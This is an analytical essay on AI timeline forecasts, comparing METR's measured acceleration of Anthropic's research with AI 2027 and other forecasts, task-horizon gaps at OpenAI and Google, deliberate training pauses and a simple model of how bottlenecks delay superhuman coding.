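METR's figures imply that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's overall pace by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo, who made their most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. In December 2025, he had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning and he expected that growth to run into limits.

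All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such an AI could also take over the coding, so this implies an automated coder by then too. They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of researcher uplift | Mid-2028 |
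| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods' agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic. The last method also relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find the problem, a date taken from those simulations deserves little weight.

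Their estimate that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of AI 2027 also depends on how they convert METR's figure. If half of progress comes from algorithms, an overall pace of 1.7 requires a research progress multiplier of 2.4. The scenario has a multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 at the start of 2027, so this simpler conversion gives a lead of less than two months. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, AI's share of it would raise the pace to only about 1.24 times the old pace.

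Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some forecasters are overreacting now because they had dismissed the companies' earlier statements about how fast they were moving. Naam reports that the economists Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, so AI would account for less of it.

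### Earlier forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on whether AI progress would become three times as fast. Participants estimated how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among eight experts, who had experience in AI or in forecasting it, and 8% among ten superforecasters, who had outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

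Participants then forecast again, supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most participants evidently expected something other than research ability to hold progress back. But experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

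METR's later measurement can't settle the survey question, which covers two full years. If Anthropic spent one year at 1.9 times the baseline pace, it would need to spend the next at 4.1 times the baseline to average three. But the survey's baseline is probably slower than the one METR used in 2026, because progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in early 2024. If METR's baseline is 1.5 times the survey's, Anthropic is now at almost three times the survey's baseline. The superforecasters' 8% therefore looks low if METR is right, though one company's index is an imperfect substitute for the survey's definition. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to cause an acceleration, which fits METR's finding that training compute didn't cause Anthropic's.

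Forecasts made much closer to the event were also too low. Soon after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, in which he accepted an estimate that AI had raised labour productivity 1.6-fold and calculated that this made the overall pace about 1.2 times as fast. He thought the model's jump in scores was most likely due to chance or an unusually large increase in training compute. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An earlier Redwood Research essay, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, forecast that AI might make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027.

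These forecasters discounted staff surveys because METR's first trial had shown how badly developers misjudge their own speed. Discounting the surveys was sensible given the evidence, but it led the forecasters to estimate a much smaller effect of AI on the overall pace than METR later did. Overestimating the compute bottleneck could have caused the same error.

AI 2027 compares less well on time horizons. The April 2025 model's central path reached an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours early in 2026, so horizons would have to double roughly every two months to match that path by the end of the year. Todd more recently estimated a horizon of 30–40 hours for the best models, based on Anthropic's index.

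### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The gap is even larger when companies measure AI on the work their own staff give it. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data that OpenAI published in September and November 2026 and data that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure is 16 minutes, after Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

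He compares this with the usual rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. That rule predicts about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its horizon, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its horizon. AI 2027's forecast was more than 100 times too long.

One reason for the gap is that METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert who already knows the problem may be up to ten times as fast. A nine-hour task on METR's scale might take one of OpenAI's own engineers less than an hour. If the full tenfold difference applies, the gap shrinks to about three- or fourfold. Much of the remaining gap may exist because real requests are messier than benchmark tasks.

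Horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which predates OpenAI's figures, estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a third to a half as long on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. By that estimate, an AI with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked programming and four to six hours on typical company work.

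Forecasters can allow for a constant gap between benchmark tasks and real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if time horizons double every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Lifland's April 2025 forecast allowed for a 20-fold gap between METR's tasks and a company's real projects, so Naam's figures would add about one more doubling. They are a bigger problem for forecasts like Jurkovic's, which required a time horizon of only 1.5 months on METR's scale.

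A growing gap between METR's tasks and internal work would add much more delay, and Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the gap is growing. Going from 16 minutes to a month of work takes 9.3 doublings, which is about three years at four months per doubling and more than six years at eight. But the evidence for slow growth covers only five months at one company, and staff may have given better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Redwood Research found no sign that the gap was growing quickly.

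### Deliberate slowdowns in the record

AI companies also deliberately paused some of their training in 2026, which makes that year's pace of progress harder to interpret. ETV Bharat reports that Amodei called for slower development while METR was still working at Anthropic. If a company spent ten months at twice its old pace and two months making no progress, it would average 1.67 times its old pace. Someone who didn't know about the pause could mistake the shortfall for the effect of a bottleneck.

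A pause in large training runs doesn't necessarily stop research. Staff can keep running small experiments, perhaps with chips the pause has freed, and a later model can use what they learned. Progress would then appear to stall and later jump. If a company finishes a model but doesn't release it, public indexes also understate what its researchers have achieved.

Before August 2026, AI Futures Project's forecasters had not agreed whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and some explicitly assumed none. The project now forecasts when each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically possible. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, critics and defenders of the forecast will therefore have to estimate how much time companies lost to deliberate slowdowns.

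### How much delay bottlenecks can cause

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that superhuman coding is four years away at the pace AI research would have without AI help. If that help doubles the pace every year, the progress made after T years is:

progress = (2^T − 1) / ln 2

Progress reaches four years' worth when T is 1.9. The table compares this with weaker kinds of help.

| How AI help changes the pace | Years until superhuman coding | Added delay |
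|---|---|---|
| Doubles it every year | 1.9 | n/a |
| Doubles it in the first year, then no further gain | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Doubles it every two years | 2.5 | 7 months |
| Raises it at the same yearly rate, but only to 1.5 times | 2.8 | 10 months |
| None | 4.0 | 25 months |

Capping progress at twice the old pace delays the milestone by only about four months, because the cap makes no difference in the first year and the milestone is close by the time it does. The cap matters far more afterwards. If the next milestone needs another ten years of progress at the old pace, a company that keeps doubling its speed reaches it in 1.5 years, while a company capped at twice the old pace takes five.

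If METR is right, Anthropic is working at about double its former speed, and would continue at that speed even if a bottleneck stopped all further acceleration today. Work that would have taken four years at the former speed would then take two years, compared with 1.3 years if the pace kept doubling, so the bottleneck would add about nine months.

These delays have an upper limit only if the underlying pace holds. Progress could fall below its old rate if growth in compute slowed or AI ran short of training data for long projects. If the underlying pace dropped by a quarter after two years and AI gave no help, the four years of work would take four years and eight months. A longer or deeper slowdown would add more.

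Even assuming that AI helps little with research, a forecaster who expects superhuman coding in the late 2030s must therefore expect the underlying pace to fall or think that much more than four years of work remains.
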